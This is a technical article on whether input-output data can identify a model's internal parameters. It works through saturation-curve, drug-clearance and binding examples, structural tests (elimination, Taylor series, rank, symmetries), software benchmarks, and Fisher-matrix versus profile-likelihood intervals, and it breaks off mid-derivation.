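# Whether behavioural data can identify a model's internal parameters: identifiability in nonlinear and learned systems

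## What it means for behaviour to identify parameters

A mathematical model is identifiable when complete knowledge of its input-output behaviour would be enough to determine the values of its internal parameters. The issue arises when people can observe a system's inputs and outputs but cannot measure its internals. Behavioural data are records of those inputs and outputs. For example, a pharmacologist who wants to know how fast a patient's liver removes a drug has only the doses and some blood samples. Similarly, someone who queries a trained neural network has the queries and answers but no direct measurement of its weights, the numbers set by training.

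Researchers usually write down a model, adjust its parameters until its predictions match the data, and take the resulting values as estimates of the real ones. This is sound only if no very different values would have matched equally well, and in many models a wide range of values would match.

The control theorists Bellman and Åström introduced the term "structural identifiability" in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970). They wanted to know how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They focused mostly on compartmental models, which describe how a substance moves between connected pools such as blood and tissue. Koopmans and Reiersol had already given the problem a general statistical form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950), where they listed earlier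 versions from economics, psychology and biometrics.

### A model as a map

Let θ stand for the whole list of parameters and Θ for the set of values that the modeller allows. Each θ yields one function f_θ from inputs to outputs, and that function is the behaviour. A model is then a map from parameters to behaviours, and it is identifiable if the map never sends two settings to the same behaviour:

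f_θ = f_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

When measurements are noisy, each θ determines a probability distribution over the possible data, and the model is identifiable if different θ give different distributions (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025, *Think before you fit*). *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines identifiability for a single parameter. A parameter is identifiable if any two settings of the model's parameters that produce the same output give it the same value, even if the other parameters differ. Some of a model's parameters can therefore be identifiable when others are not.

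All the parameter settings that produce the same behaviour as θ form the equivalence class of θ. Behavioural data can at best identify this class. To pick out one member, the investigator needs something else, such as a measurement of the internals or an assumption from outside the data.

The simplest case is y = abx. If the data show that y = 6x, then a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. Multiplying a by any nonzero number λ and dividing b by λ does not change the behaviour. This change of parameters is a symmetry of the model, and it generates an infinite equivalence class of parameter pairs. The experimenter can identify the product ab, but not a or b separately, no matter how many inputs they try.

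The same symmetry can hide in equations where nobody would notice it at a glance. *Web-based Structural Identifiability Analyzer* (2021), a paper on an online tool for such checks, works through the Lotka-Volterra equations for prey x₁ and predators x₂:

x₁′ = ax₁ − bx₁x₂ and x₂′ = −cx₂ + dx₁x₂.

If an ecologist counts only the prey, multiplying b by λ and dividing the number of predators by λ does not change the prey curve. The ecologist therefore cannot distinguish a few effective predators from many less effective ones. The symmetry involves the hidden state as well as the parameters, so the prey counts determine neither b nor the absolute number of predators. Wieland and colleagues call this non-observability.

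### Unique nearby, or unique everywhere

The function y = exp(−at) + exp(−bt) is the sum of two decays with rates a and b. At t = 0, its slope is −(a + b) and its second derivative is a² + b². These two values determine a + b and ab, and hence the pair of rates. But swapping a and b does not change y, so no measurement of y can determine which rate is a and which is b. When the rates differ, the equivalence class has two members, (a, b) and (b, a).

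Preston and colleagues use this example to distinguish local from global identifiability. A setting is locally identifiable if some neighbourhood of it contains no other setting with the same behaviour, and globally identifiable if Θ contains none. The setting a = 1 and b = 5 is locally identifiable because any small change to the rates changes y. It is not globally identifiable, because a = 5 and b = 1 is also in Θ and gives the same curve. The modeller can remove the ambiguity by requiring a > b. *Algebra, Geometry and Topology of ERK Kinetics* (2021), a study of models of a signalling protein in cells, classifies identifiability by whether the typical equivalence class has one member, finitely many or infinitely many.

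Whether a swap matters depends on what the parameters mean. If the two decays are interchangeable, their labels carry no information, and ignoring the symmetry loses nothing. Swapping two hidden neurons in a network, along with their connections, is a relabelling of this kind. In a chemical example from *Web-based Structural Identifiability Analyzer*, however, the two rates belong to different reactions. One experiment determines both rates but not which reaction is faster. According to the tool's analysis, resolving this ambiguity takes at most three experiments.

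### The saturation curve

A third formula shows a different kind of failure:

y = Vx/(K + x).

In the equation y = Vx/(K + x), the output y rises with the input x and levels off towards a ceiling V, and K is the input at which y reaches half the ceiling. Biochemists know this as the Michaelis-Menten equation, in which x is the concentration of a substance and y is the rate at which an enzyme converts it. When x is far below K, the x in the denominator hardly matters and y ≈ (V/K)x. The curve is almost a straight line in that range, and its slope determines only the ratio V/K, not V and K separately.

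Suppose that V = K = 100 and that an experimenter measures the output at x = 1 and x = 2, recording exactly the values on the curve, 100/101 (about 0.990) and 200/102 (about 1.961). The experimenter knows the formula and knows that each reading carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. How tightly do these two readings constrain K?

Without noise they would confine it completely. Write r for the second output divided by the first. Then r = 2(K + 1)/(K + 2), which rearranges to

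K = 2(r − 1)/(2 − r).

Substituting r = 202/102 gives K = 100 exactly, and V can then be calculated. K is therefore structurally identifiable, meaning that perfect data from this kind of experiment would determine it. It is also globally identifiable, because each r between 1 and 2 corresponds to a single positive K.

The estimate of K is sensitive to noise because the formula's denominator, 2 − r, is only about 0.02. This denominator measures how far the two points depart from a straight line through the origin. If the second reading had been one standard deviation lower, at 1.911, the formula would have given K ≈ 26.5. If it had been one standard deviation higher, r would have exceeded 2 and K would have been negative. A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand confine it to a bounded range. The Fisher information matrix and the profile likelihood are two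 standard tools for checking this, but they can disagree on a curved model like this one.

Definitions of practical identifiability differ slightly. Wieland and colleagues require a parameter's confidence interval to be finite, while Preston and colleagues require its uncertainty to be acceptably low. The first criterion can be applied without judging how much precision is enough, but a parameter whose interval runs from 1 to a million would meet it.

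Schnell (2026), in *From Signals to Measurands*, simulated the same problem at the scale of a real laboratory experiment. His two simulated records showed an enzyme using up its substrate, both with K = 50 micromolar and the same noise model. One began at 10 micromolar, far below K, and the other at 200. Both fits looked good by the usual statistic. The record that began at 200 confined K to between 48.4 and 50.5 micromolar, but the one that began at 10 gave no finite upper bound. Quadrupling the observations in that record over the same time window still left K uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred, and most repetitions gave no upper bound within the range he searched.

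The ceiling V in such experiments is the product of the enzyme's concentration and its turnover rate (how many molecules each enzyme unit converts per minute). Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, fitted these two parameters and K to small synthetic data sets. Measurements taken where the curve had levelled off constrained only V, and measurements at low substrate concentration constrained only V divided by K. Better-placed measurements of the rate would separate V from K, but none would separate V's two factors, because the rate depends only on their product, as with a and b.

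Structural and practical identifiability are easy to confuse. *Beyond the Michaelis-Menten equation* describes K as structurally unidentifiable when the concentration is far above K. Strictly, this is true only of the approximate formula, which no longer contains K. The exact curve depends on K at every concentration, and only noise makes K hard to identify. The ERK study found the same difference in larger models. Three models of the protein's kinetics were structurally identifiable, at least at almost all parameter values, but only the simplest was practically identifiable from the experimental data.

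### Why good prediction does not settle it

If V = K = 1000 instead of the true V = K = 100, the predictions at x = 1 and x = 2 become 0.999 and 1.996, each within one standard deviation of the recorded value. The wrong model would also predict fresh data at low inputs very well. But at x = 1000 the true curve gives about 91 and the wrong one gives 500.

A model can therefore predict well without its parameters being identified, and prediction may be all the modeller needs. Preston and colleagues give the example of the function 1 + 1/θ. When θ is large, its exact value barely affects the output, so it is almost impossible to recover from the output. Not knowing θ is harmless as long as the model is used in conditions like those in which it was fitted, but in other conditions, parameters that had no visible effect during fitting can become decisive.

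### What the verdict depends on

Jacquez and Greif (1985) argue in *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability* that identifiability belongs to a particular model under particular experiments, and that calling a system identifiable, as people often do, confuses the issue. The saturation curve supports their point. If the two measurements are moved to x = 50 and x = 200 and the noise stays at 0.05, the outputs are about 33.3 and 66.7, and an error of one standard deviation in the second reading now shifts the computed K from 100 to about 100.2. The enzyme and the instrument are the same, and only the permitted inputs have changed. A far more precise instrument at the original two inputs would also have helped, since noise matters only relative to the curvature it obscures.

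Whether a parameter is identifiable can depend on what the model class assumes about the distribution of unobserved quantities. Koopmans and Reiersol consider two linearly related quantities, both measured with normally distributed error. If the true values are also normally distributed, the slope of the line cannot be determined, even from the exact joint distribution of the measurements. Almost any slope will fit if one assigns the true values a small enough variance and attributes the remaining scatter to error. If the true values follow some other distribution, the slope can in general be determined. Researchers therefore have a motive to assume whatever makes their parameter identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersol warn against this and argue that the specification should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon and perhaps on simplicity.

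### Weights, states, mechanisms and goals

The phrase "internal parameters" doesn't cover everything people hope to learn from behaviour, especially with learned systems. The most literal target is the weights. Another is the internal states, the values that the system's hidden quantities take as it runs. A third is the mechanism, which consists of those states and the rules by which they produce the output. If one treats the system as an agent that chooses, its beliefs and goals are also targets.

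An answer about whether behaviour identifies a model's weights may not hold for its hidden states or its mechanism. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit and computes s = ax and then y = bs. Doubling a and halving b changes the weights and doubles the hidden state, but the output stays the same, and so does the mechanism, apart from its units. Two programs can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs agree for every n, but relabelling their variables cannot turn one procedure into the other.

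Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested prediction, states and mechanism separately on a system whose true equations were known. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe how a nerve cell fires, using three hidden "gate" variables that control the flow of ions. The researchers trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then fitted a decoder from each model's internal state and the voltage to the true gates. In experiments where the voltage followed a preset course, the decoder accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the fast sodium gate. This is weaker evidence that the model had recovered the gate than it appears, because a decoder that used the voltage alone already reached 97.6%. On the same samples, the rate of change that the learned model implied for that gate did not match the true equations.

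Specifying more of a model's structure in advance can improve recovery of the rest. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) specified part of a neuron's equations, left the gating of one channel to be learned, and recovered that gating accurately from a single simulated voltage trace. This is evidence that gating can be learned within a well-chosen model class, but it does not prove that no other gating would have fitted the trace.

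The ab problem also arises for beliefs and goals. Suppose that an agent will pay at most 10 for a lottery ticket, and that it values a gamble at the probability of winning times the worth of the prize. It may think the prize is worth 20 and its chance of winning is one half, or that the prize is worth 100 and its chance is one tenth. The price fixes only the product of the agent's probability of winning and the value it places on the prize. Even knowing all the weights would not automatically settle which is correct, because we would still need an account of which facts about the weights make it true that the agent has a particular belief or goal.

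## Testing the equations before collecting data

Structural identifiability depends only on the model's equations, the inputs and the choice of what to measure, so a modeller can test for it before running any experiment. Inspecting the equation is enough for y = abx, but inspection often fails for models with hidden states that change over time, because those states make it hard to see how the parameters combine. For such models, the modeller can eliminate the hidden states, match Taylor coefficients, compute the rank of a matrix or search for symmetries.

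One small example is enough to show all of these. Suppose that an enzyme removes a drug from the body at a rate that follows the saturation curve, and that an instrument gives a reading y proportional to the amount x of drug:

dx/dt = −Vx/(K + x) and y = cx.

The experimenter does not measure x directly or know the calibration factor c. The four unknowns are therefore V, K, c and the starting value of x.

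### Eliminating the hidden state

Since x = y/c, the hidden state can be replaced wherever it occurs:

dy/dt = c · dx/dt = −cV(y/c)/(K + y/c) = −(cV)y/(cK + y).

The result is an input-output equation, meaning one that contains only measured quantities, inputs (there are none here) and constants. The three parameters now appear only in the products A = cV and B = cK, so a perfect record of y can reveal at most A and B. It does reveal both, as a rearrangement shows:

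y/(−dy/dt) = B/A + y/A.

The left-hand side, plotted against y, is a straight line with slope 1/A and intercept B/A. Two points on the line determine A and B, and so the ratio V/K = A/B. But they don't determine V, K or c individually. For example, the settings V = 10, K = 5, c = 1 and V = 20, K = 10, c = 1/2 give the same readings if the second patient starts with twice as much drug.

The identifiable ratio, V/K = A/B, is the fraction of the drug that disappears per unit of time once x is far below K. Demin, Pogudin and Rackauckas (2026), in *Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them*, give the linear version of this example, in which x decays at a constant fractional rate and the reading is again proportional to x. In that version too, the output determines the decay rate and the product of the calibration factor and the state, but not the state itself.

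The same procedure works for larger models whose equations are ratios of polynomials. The analyst differentiates the output equations repeatedly, combines the results until the hidden states cancel, and scales the final equation so that one coefficient is 1. The other coefficients are functions of the parameters. If the output determines these coefficients, any parameter with a unique value given them is globally identifiable.

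Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, works through a case with two solutions. A drug enters the blood at a known rate u, passes into a tissue at rate a₂₁, returns at rate a₁₂ and leaves the body from the blood at rate a₀₁. If the experimenter measures only the tissue, eliminating the blood gives

y″ + (a₀₁ + a₁₂ + a₂₁)y′ + a₀₁a₁₂y = a₂₁u.

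The right-hand side gives a₂₁, and the left-hand side then gives the sum and product of a₀₁ and a₁₂. As with the sum of two decays, these determine the two values but not which rate has which value. Measuring the blood instead would determine all three rates. With no input, neither measurement would determine any of them.

The output does not always determine the coefficients of the equation that elimination produces. Alsammani illustrates this with a hidden state x that never changes and two outputs, y₁ = x and y₂ = θx + θ². Eliminating x gives y₂ − θy₁ − θ² = 0, where θ appears as a coefficient. But both outputs are constant, so one experiment gives only one quadratic equation, whose roots are the true θ and −θ − x. A second experiment with a different x would identify θ.

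An older program, DAISY, wrongly classifies θ as globally identifiable from one experiment. The Julia package StructuralIdentifiability.jl checks whether the terms of the equation vary independently over time and prints a warning if they do not. In a benchmark collection that Alsammani cites, only one model failed this check.

### Matching Taylor coefficients

The value of y at the start, together with its slope and higher derivatives there, determines the whole curve. These numbers are, up to fixed factors, the coefficients of its Taylor series. Write y₀ for the starting value and y₁ and y₂ for the first and second derivatives. In the drug example,

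y₁ = −Ay₀/(B + y₀) and y₂ = A²By₀/(B + y₀)³.

Solving these equations gives

B = y₀²y₂/(y₁² − y₀y₂) and A = −y₁(B + y₀)/y₀.

For instance, if y₀ = 1, y₁ = −1/2 and y₂ = 1/8, the only solution is A = B = 1, so the Taylor test confirms that A and B are globally identifiable. It also confirms that the original four unknowns are not, because the third and later derivatives follow from y₀, A and B and add no equation that could separate V, K and c.

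The answer is global only when the analyst can find every solution of the equations. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2011), in *Structural Identifiability of Systems Biology Models*, compared the available methods on six biological models and noted that Taylor equations are often too complicated to give more than a local answer. They also considered it a major weakness that there was no general limit on how many derivatives an analyst might need. Without one, failing to find a unique solution doesn't prove that the parameters can't be uniquely determined, since the next derivative might supply the missing equation. For models built from ratios of polynomials, Demin and colleagues now give a limit: derivatives up to an order equal to the number of states plus the number of parameters are enough. In the drug example this limit is four, although two is enough.

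### The rank test

The rank test uses the same derivatives but avoids solving for the parameters. It treats each parameter as an extra hidden state whose rate of change is zero, so the task is to recover the unknown starting values of x, V, K and c.

The analyst calculates the derivatives of y from the model, replacing dx/dt by its formula each time it appears. Mathematicians call the results Lie derivatives. Here they are

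y = cx, dy/dt = −cVx/(K + x) and d²y/dt² = cV²Kx/(K + x)³.

The next step is to work out how much each of these changes when one unknown changes slightly. At x = V = K = c = 1, the partial derivatives are:

| | x | V | K | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dy/dt | −1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| d²y/dt² | −1/16 | 1/4 | −1/16 | 1/8 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. Here the column for c is the sum of the other three, which are independent, so the rank is 3 for 4 unknowns. Higher derivatives add rows but cannot raise the rank. Every derivative of y depends only on cx, cV and cK, so the same relation between the columns holds in every row.

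To test a single unknown, the analyst deletes its column. If the rank falls, that unknown is locally identifiable. Here the rank stays at 3 whichever column is deleted, so none of the four unknowns is identifiable.

If the experimenter injects a known dose, the starting value of x is no longer unknown. Its column drops out of the matrix, leaving three unknowns and a rank of 3. The three parameters are globally identifiable, because c = y(0)/x(0), V = A/c and K = B/c. This works for any starting amount except zero, when the reading stays at zero and cannot be used to find the parameters.

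The rank test gives only local answers, because partial derivatives describe small changes. In the blood-and-tissue model, all three rates would pass because no small change to a₀₁ and a₁₂ preserves the output, but the test would miss that swapping their values does.

Alsammani simulated such a swap in a cholera model in which people catch the disease from each other and from contaminated water. One setting had a recovery rate of 0.5 and a pathogen decay rate in water of 0.25. The other swapped these two values and changed waterborne transmission and the starting state to compensate. The curves of new infections differed by less than 10⁻¹³, but the number of people infected at a given time differed by up to 9% of the population.

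### Searching for symmetries

The relation between the columns has a simple source. For any positive λ, the change

(x, V, K, c) → (λx, λV, λK, c/λ)

multiplies both sides of the equation for dx/dt by λ and leaves y = cx as it was. It amounts to measuring the drug in a different unit and recalibrating the instrument to match. Nothing in the readings fixes the unit. A known dose does, because it forces λ to equal 1.

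*Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for transformations of the states and parameters that preserve the outputs at every moment. These transformations start from no change and grow smoothly. The transformed states must still obey the model, and to first order this requirement gives a set of linear equations for the direction of change. In the drug example, one solution is to change x, V, K and c in the proportions x : V : K : −c, which is the combination of columns that cancels in the rank test.

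Their main theorem states that a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when every symmetry of this kind leaves it unchanged. *Framing structural identifiability in terms of parameter symmetries* (2024) had already linked symmetries to identifiability for parameters alone, and the newer theorem also covers hidden states. The theorem tests only local identifiability, because a transformation that grows smoothly from no change cannot produce an isolated swap such as (a, b) → (b, a).

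A search that only tries rescalings can miss continuous symmetries too. In an epidemic model that Alsammani analyses, the data are hospital admissions, which equal the hospitalisation rate η times the number of infectious people. Doubling all the population groups and halving both η and the transmission rate leaves admissions unchanged, but only if η/2 is also added to the recovery rate γ. This addition keeps γ + η, the total rate at which people stop being infectious, constant. Because the change to γ is an addition that depends on η, no common rescaling of the quantities reproduces it.

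### A binding curve with three parameters

The column argument also applies to models without hidden dynamics. Consider a receptor with two different binding sites for a molecule at concentration x. The constants KI and KII measure how strongly each site binds the molecule when the other is empty. A third parameter, F, is the factor by which occupying one site strengthens binding at the other, so F = 1 means that the sites act independently. The fraction of sites occupied is

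y = (sx + 2mx²)/(2(1 + sx + mx²)), where s = KI + KII and m = F·KI·KII.

The curve depends on the three parameters only through the two numbers s and m, so very different sites can produce almost the same curve. With the binding constants in inverse micromolar, the setting (KI, KII, F) = (500, 500, 1) describes two equal, independent sites, and (997.5, 2.5, 100) describes two very unequal sites that cooperate strongly. In both, s is 1,000. The values of m are 250,000 and 249,375, which differ by 0.25%, and the predicted occupancies never differ by more than about 0.0004. Raising F from 100 to about 100.25 in the second setting would make the curves identical.

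Linear regression exposes the problem. Write a₁ = KI, a₂ = KII and a₃ = F·KI·KII. Multiplying out the denominator and collecting terms gives

y = a₁x(½ − y) + a₂x(½ − y) + a₃x²(1 − y).

The design matrix of a regression has one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown coefficient. Here the columns for a₁ and a₂ both contain x(½ − y), so they are identical, and raising a₁ while lowering a₂ by the same amount changes no prediction. The matrix has rank 2, but there are 3 unknowns. Measuring at more concentrations does not raise the rank, because the entries for a₁ and a₂ are equal in every new row.

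The curve still sets a lower limit on F. With s = 1,000, the product KI·KII cannot exceed 500 × 500, so m = 250,000 requires F to be at least 1. A perfect binding curve would therefore rule out sites that hinder each other, but would not limit how strongly they cooperate.

### What current software can handle

Computer programs now run these tests, but their speed depends heavily on whether the user is testing for local or global identifiability. Rey Barreiro and Villaverde (2022), in *Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis*, compared twelve methods, excluding purely numerical ones, and warned that symbolic calculations quickly become computationally demanding, even for moderately sized models.

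In a 2025 update of their review, with Mio Heinrich as first author, Wieland and colleagues filled that gap with a program called StrucID. It picks random parameter values, simulates how the outputs respond to small changes in each parameter, and computes the rank of the resulting matrix. StrucID analysed each of sixteen models in less than two seconds and made no errors. STRIKE-GOLDD, which computes Lie derivatives symbolically, took hours on some of the same models.

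Alsammani cites timings for global identifiability from the elimination algorithm behind StructuralIdentifiability.jl. These timings come from different hardware and an earlier version, so only large differences are informative.

| Program and model | States | Parameters | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrucID, NF-κB cell signalling | 15 | 29 | local | 0.26 seconds |
| STRIKE-GOLDD, same model | 15 | 29 | local | 4.4 hours |
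| StrucID, a drug model | 4 | 9 | local | 0.07 seconds |
| STRIKE-GOLDD, same model | 4 | 9 | local | stopped after 36 hours |
| Julia elimination algorithm, MAPK cell signalling | 12 | 22 | global | about 40 seconds |
| Julia elimination algorithm, another drug model | 4 | 7 | global | about 400 seconds |
| Julia elimination algorithm, an NF-κB model | 15 | not stated | global | unfinished after 5 hours |

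A model's size alone does not predict how long the test takes. The drug model with four states took ten times as long as the signalling model with twelve, because eliminating variables can produce equations with enormous numbers of terms.

A newer algorithm by Demin and colleagues computes all the identifiable combinations of parameters and states. On a laptop, it took between 0.2 seconds and six minutes on each of their six test cases. The slowest case had not finished after 48 hours when they skipped the step that first finds the identifiable combinations of parameters alone.

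Wieland and colleagues' timings support their conclusion that structural identifiability analysis is "effectively solved for all practical purposes" for local analysis of models with tens of parameters. The conclusion is too strong for symbolic and global analysis. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) reports an attempt to screen a large family of gene-network models on a computing cluster. Thousands passed, but the analyses of many highly nonlinear models had not finished after 24 hours, so the identifiability of those models remained unknown.

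Many symbolic programs also require equations made of ratios of polynomials. An analyst can often meet this requirement by adding states. For example, if a model contains a neural network with tanh units, each unit's output h satisfies dh/dt = (1 − h²) times the rate of change of its input, which is a polynomial equation. Alsammani notes that this adds one state per hidden unit, so analysing large networks takes a lot of computation. Common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, satisfy no such equation, so analysing them requires different theorems.

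### What a pass does not promise

Preston and colleagues call structural identifiability "just a minimum requirement". A model can have full rank even when the available data barely constrain its parameters, as with the two readings on the saturation curve.

A pass also applies only to almost all parameter values and starting states. In the drug example, knowing the dose solved the problem only because the dose was not zero. Alsammani advises modellers to check such special values separately, because the StructuralIdentifiability.jl option for known starting states assumes that those states are not special. Many of the fast programs also use random numbers, so their results have a small probability of being wrong, which the user can usually set.

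Passing these tests is also not evidence that the equations are right. Suppose the kidneys also remove some of the drug, at a rate proportional to x, and the modeller has left this out. With a known dose, the model still passes every test in this section, and a fit will still return values for V and K. Those values will be wrong because they must also account for the drug that the kidneys remove. The modeller would need data to discover the mistake. If the readings were precise, a plot of y/(−dy/dt) against y could reveal it by curving instead of forming a straight line.

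## Linearised tests, how they mislead, and the profile likelihood

After the equations pass a structural test, the modeller still has to find out how tightly the actual data constrain each parameter. Most people start with a linearised test, which replaces the model's predictions near the best fit with a first-order approximation and calculates how far the parameters could move before the effect could be distinguished from noise. The calculation is quick and often accurate, but when it is wrong, it still produces an interval or a rank that shows no sign of the error.

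### Sensitivities and the Fisher matrix

For n readings and k parameters, the sensitivity matrix J has n rows and k columns. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which the i-th prediction changes with the j-th parameter. Each row corresponds to a reading that the experimenter takes. The rank test for the drug model used a similar matrix, but its rows corresponded to successive derivatives of an ideal output.

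The usual measure of misfit is χ². To compute it, divide each difference between prediction and reading by the noise level σ, square the results and add them up. A small change d in the parameters changes the predictions by about Jd. If the model fitted the readings exactly before the change, χ² rises from zero to about dᵀFd, where

F = JᵀJ/σ²

is the Fisher information matrix for independent Gaussian noise. In this approximation, the settings with equal χ² form an ellipse around the best fit, or its counterpart in more dimensions. The diagonal entries of F⁻¹ approximate the variances of the estimates, and the 95% interval for a parameter extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its best value.

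For the saturation curve y = Vx/(K + x), the two derivatives are x/(K + x) and −Vx/(K + x)². With V = K = 100 and readings at x = 1 and x = 2, J is:

| | V | K |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.00990 | −0.00980 |
| x = 2 | 0.01961 | −0.01922 |

The columns are not quite exact opposites, so the rank is 2. With σ = 0.05, the eigenvalues of F are about 0.38 and 0.0000015. The large one corresponds to changes that raise V while lowering K, which alter the slope V/K, and the tiny one to changes that raise V and K together.

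If J has full rank k at some setting θ, the inverse function theorem guarantees that θ is locally identifiable from those readings. The noise level does not affect this result, because σ rescales F without changing its rank. But the theorem does not show how far away the nearest other matching setting might be or how easily noise could shift the estimate.

Even determining the rank takes some judgement, because computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and software therefore compares them with a cutoff. A program that treats anything below 10⁻⁵ as zero would report rank 1 for the saturation curve. Expressing V and K in units a thousand times larger multiplies both eigenvalues by a million, and the same program would then report rank 2.

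### Distant solutions and vanishing slopes

Suppose y = θ² and the only reading is exactly 1, again with σ = 0.05. At θ = 1 the slope is 2, so the Fisher information is 4/0.0025 = 1,600 and the standard error is 0.025. The 95% interval is narrow, from 0.951 to 1.049, but it excludes θ = −1, which fits equally well. The Fisher calculation does not reveal this second solution because it uses only the slope at θ = 1.

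The opposite error occurs with y = θ³ and a reading of exactly 0. Every value of y has exactly one real cube root, so if the reading is within 1.96σ of the true y, θ lies between −0.46 and 0.46. But the slope at θ = 0 is zero, so the Fisher information is zero, the standard error is infinite, and by the linearised test the reading gives no information about θ.

The zero slope does reduce the benefit of better measurement, since making the instrument a thousand times more precise would shrink that interval only tenfold. But low rank at a single point does not prove that a parameter is unidentifiable. It would if the rank stayed at the same low value throughout a neighbourhood, as it does for y = abx wherever a and b are not both zero.

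### Linearising the model itself

The Fisher matrix approximates how predictions respond to parameters. Engineers also use a different approximation, linearising the model in its inputs or states around an operating point. At low input the saturation curve becomes y ≈ (V/K)x. Its derivatives with respect to V and K, at V = K = 100, are 0.01x and −0.01x. These are exact opposites at every x, so the Fisher matrix has rank 1 however many readings the experimenter takes and however precise they are.

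The approximation discards the curvature that separated V from K. The same happens in the drug model. In the full model, a known dose makes V, K and the calibration factor c identifiable. Near x = 0 the equation becomes dx/dt = −(V/K)x, and only V/K and c are identifiable, even with a known dose. A modeller who finds parameters unidentifiable in a linearised model should therefore repeat the test on the original equations.

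### Curved valleys

A receptor that binds two molecules provides an example of a different failure. Let K₁ be the constant for binding the first molecule and K₂ the constant for binding the second. The fraction of sites occupied at concentration x is

y = (K₁x + 2K₁K₂x²)/(2(1 + K₁x + K₁K₂x²)).

This is the earlier two-site curve with s = K₁ and m = K₁K₂. That curve determines s and m, so it now determines both K₁ and K₂. The regression's two columns, x(½ − y) and x²(1 − y), are independent, so the model passes the rank test.

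However, the settings (K₁, K₂) = (200, 600) and (75, 1,500), in inverse micromolar, give nearly the same curve, with predicted occupancies that never differ by more than about 0.042. The ratio K₂/K₁ is 3 in the first setting and 20 in the second, which would suggest much stronger cooperation between the sites in the second. An experimenter with a few noisy readings could easily fail to tell the two settings apart.

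The product K₁K₂ is 120,000 at (200, 600) and 112,500 at (75, 1,500), so the good fits lie close to a hyperbola of constant K₁K₂. The tangent to the hyperbola at (200, 600) reaches K₂ = 975 when K₁ has fallen to 75. The predicted occupancy there is wrong by up to 0.11, far worse than at (75, 1,500). Because an ellipse has straight axes, a long ellipse around (200, 600) includes bad fits and excludes good ones.

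Fitting the logarithms of K₁ and K₂ would help here, because it turns the hyperbola into a straight line. But the saturation curve's valley would stay open whichever parameters were logged, because the good fits extend to infinity.

### The profile likelihood

Wieland and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix is misleading for nonlinear models and recommend the profile likelihood instead. The method drops the approximation and measures the misfit directly, one parameter at a time:

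1. Fit all the parameters and record the lowest χ².
2. Move the parameter of interest a short distance from its best value and hold it there.
3. Refit all the other parameters and record the new χ².
4. Repeat in both directions until χ² has risen by more than a threshold or the search reaches the edge of the allowed range.

The profile is the resulting curve of χ² against the parameter. For a 95% interval the threshold is 3.84, the 95% point of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. If the model is linear in its parameters and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the profile is a parabola, and it gives exactly the Fisher interval because 3.84 is 1.96².

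Wieland and colleagues distinguish three shapes of profile. A closed profile rises above the threshold on both sides, and the parameter is practically identifiable. A structurally unidentifiable parameter, such as a in y = abx, produces a flat profile. An open profile crosses the threshold in one direction but levels off below it in the other, so the parameter has only a lower bound or only an upper one. More readings of the same kind can eventually close an open profile but not a flat one.

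Plotting the refitted values of the other parameters against the fixed parameter also shows which of them compensate for it. In the y = abx example, the plot would show the curve b = 6/a.

### Both methods on the saturation curve

For the readings at x = 1 and x = 2, inverting the Fisher matrix gives a standard error of about 583 for K, and a 95% interval from about −1,040 to 1,240. K is a concentration, so the negative values are meaningless, and the upper limit is an artefact of the approximation.

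The profile is easy to compute because, with K fixed, the model is linear in V and a formula gives the best-fitting V. The last column below gives each refitted curve's predicted output at x = 1,000.

| K | refitted V | χ² | predicted y at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 7.05 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 3.87 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 0.43 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.02 | 492 |
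| towards infinity | about 0.98K | 0.03 | 982 |

The profile crosses the 3.84 threshold near K = 7 on the left but levels off at about 0.03 on the right. It levels off because a straight line through the origin with slope 0.98 passes within 0.008 of both readings, and the noise is 0.05. The readings therefore rule out a K below about 7 but give no upper bound. Raising the right-hand side above the threshold would take 128 repeats of the pair, assuming the averages stayed on the curve.

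One more defect of the Fisher interval is that it depends on how the modeller writes the parameter. The same calculation gives very different answers for K, log K and 1/K:

| Method | 95% interval for K |
|---|---|
| Fisher, using K | −1,040 to 1,240 |
| Fisher, using log K | 0.001 to 9 million |
| Fisher, using 1/K | above 8, no upper limit |
| profile, using any of the three | above 7, no upper limit |

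The version with 1/K works well because the predictions are close to linear in 1/K over the range that matters. Its interval for 1/K includes zero, which corresponds to an infinite K. But a modeller would need to know the shape of the valley to choose that coordinate. The profile likelihood traces the valley without that knowledge, and it doesn't depend on the coordinate, because refitting at a fixed K is the same as refitting at a fixed log K.

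Wieland and colleagues compare the two methods on five parameters, four of them from models in synthetic biology. The Fisher interval was too wide for one parameter and too narrow for another. For a third, the interval was finite although the profile was open, so the interval hid a practical non-identifiability. A fourth parameter also had an open profile, but the Fisher matrix gave it no bounds, as if it were structurally unidentifiable. The two methods agreed only on the fifth, from a toy model with an exactly flat profile.

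### The curvature that the Fisher matrix leaves out

Some of these errors come from a specific term that the Fisher matrix omits. Write rᵢ for the residual, the prediction minus the reading, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared residuals. For a single parameter, the second derivative of the loss is

Σ(yᵢ′)² + Σrᵢyᵢ″.

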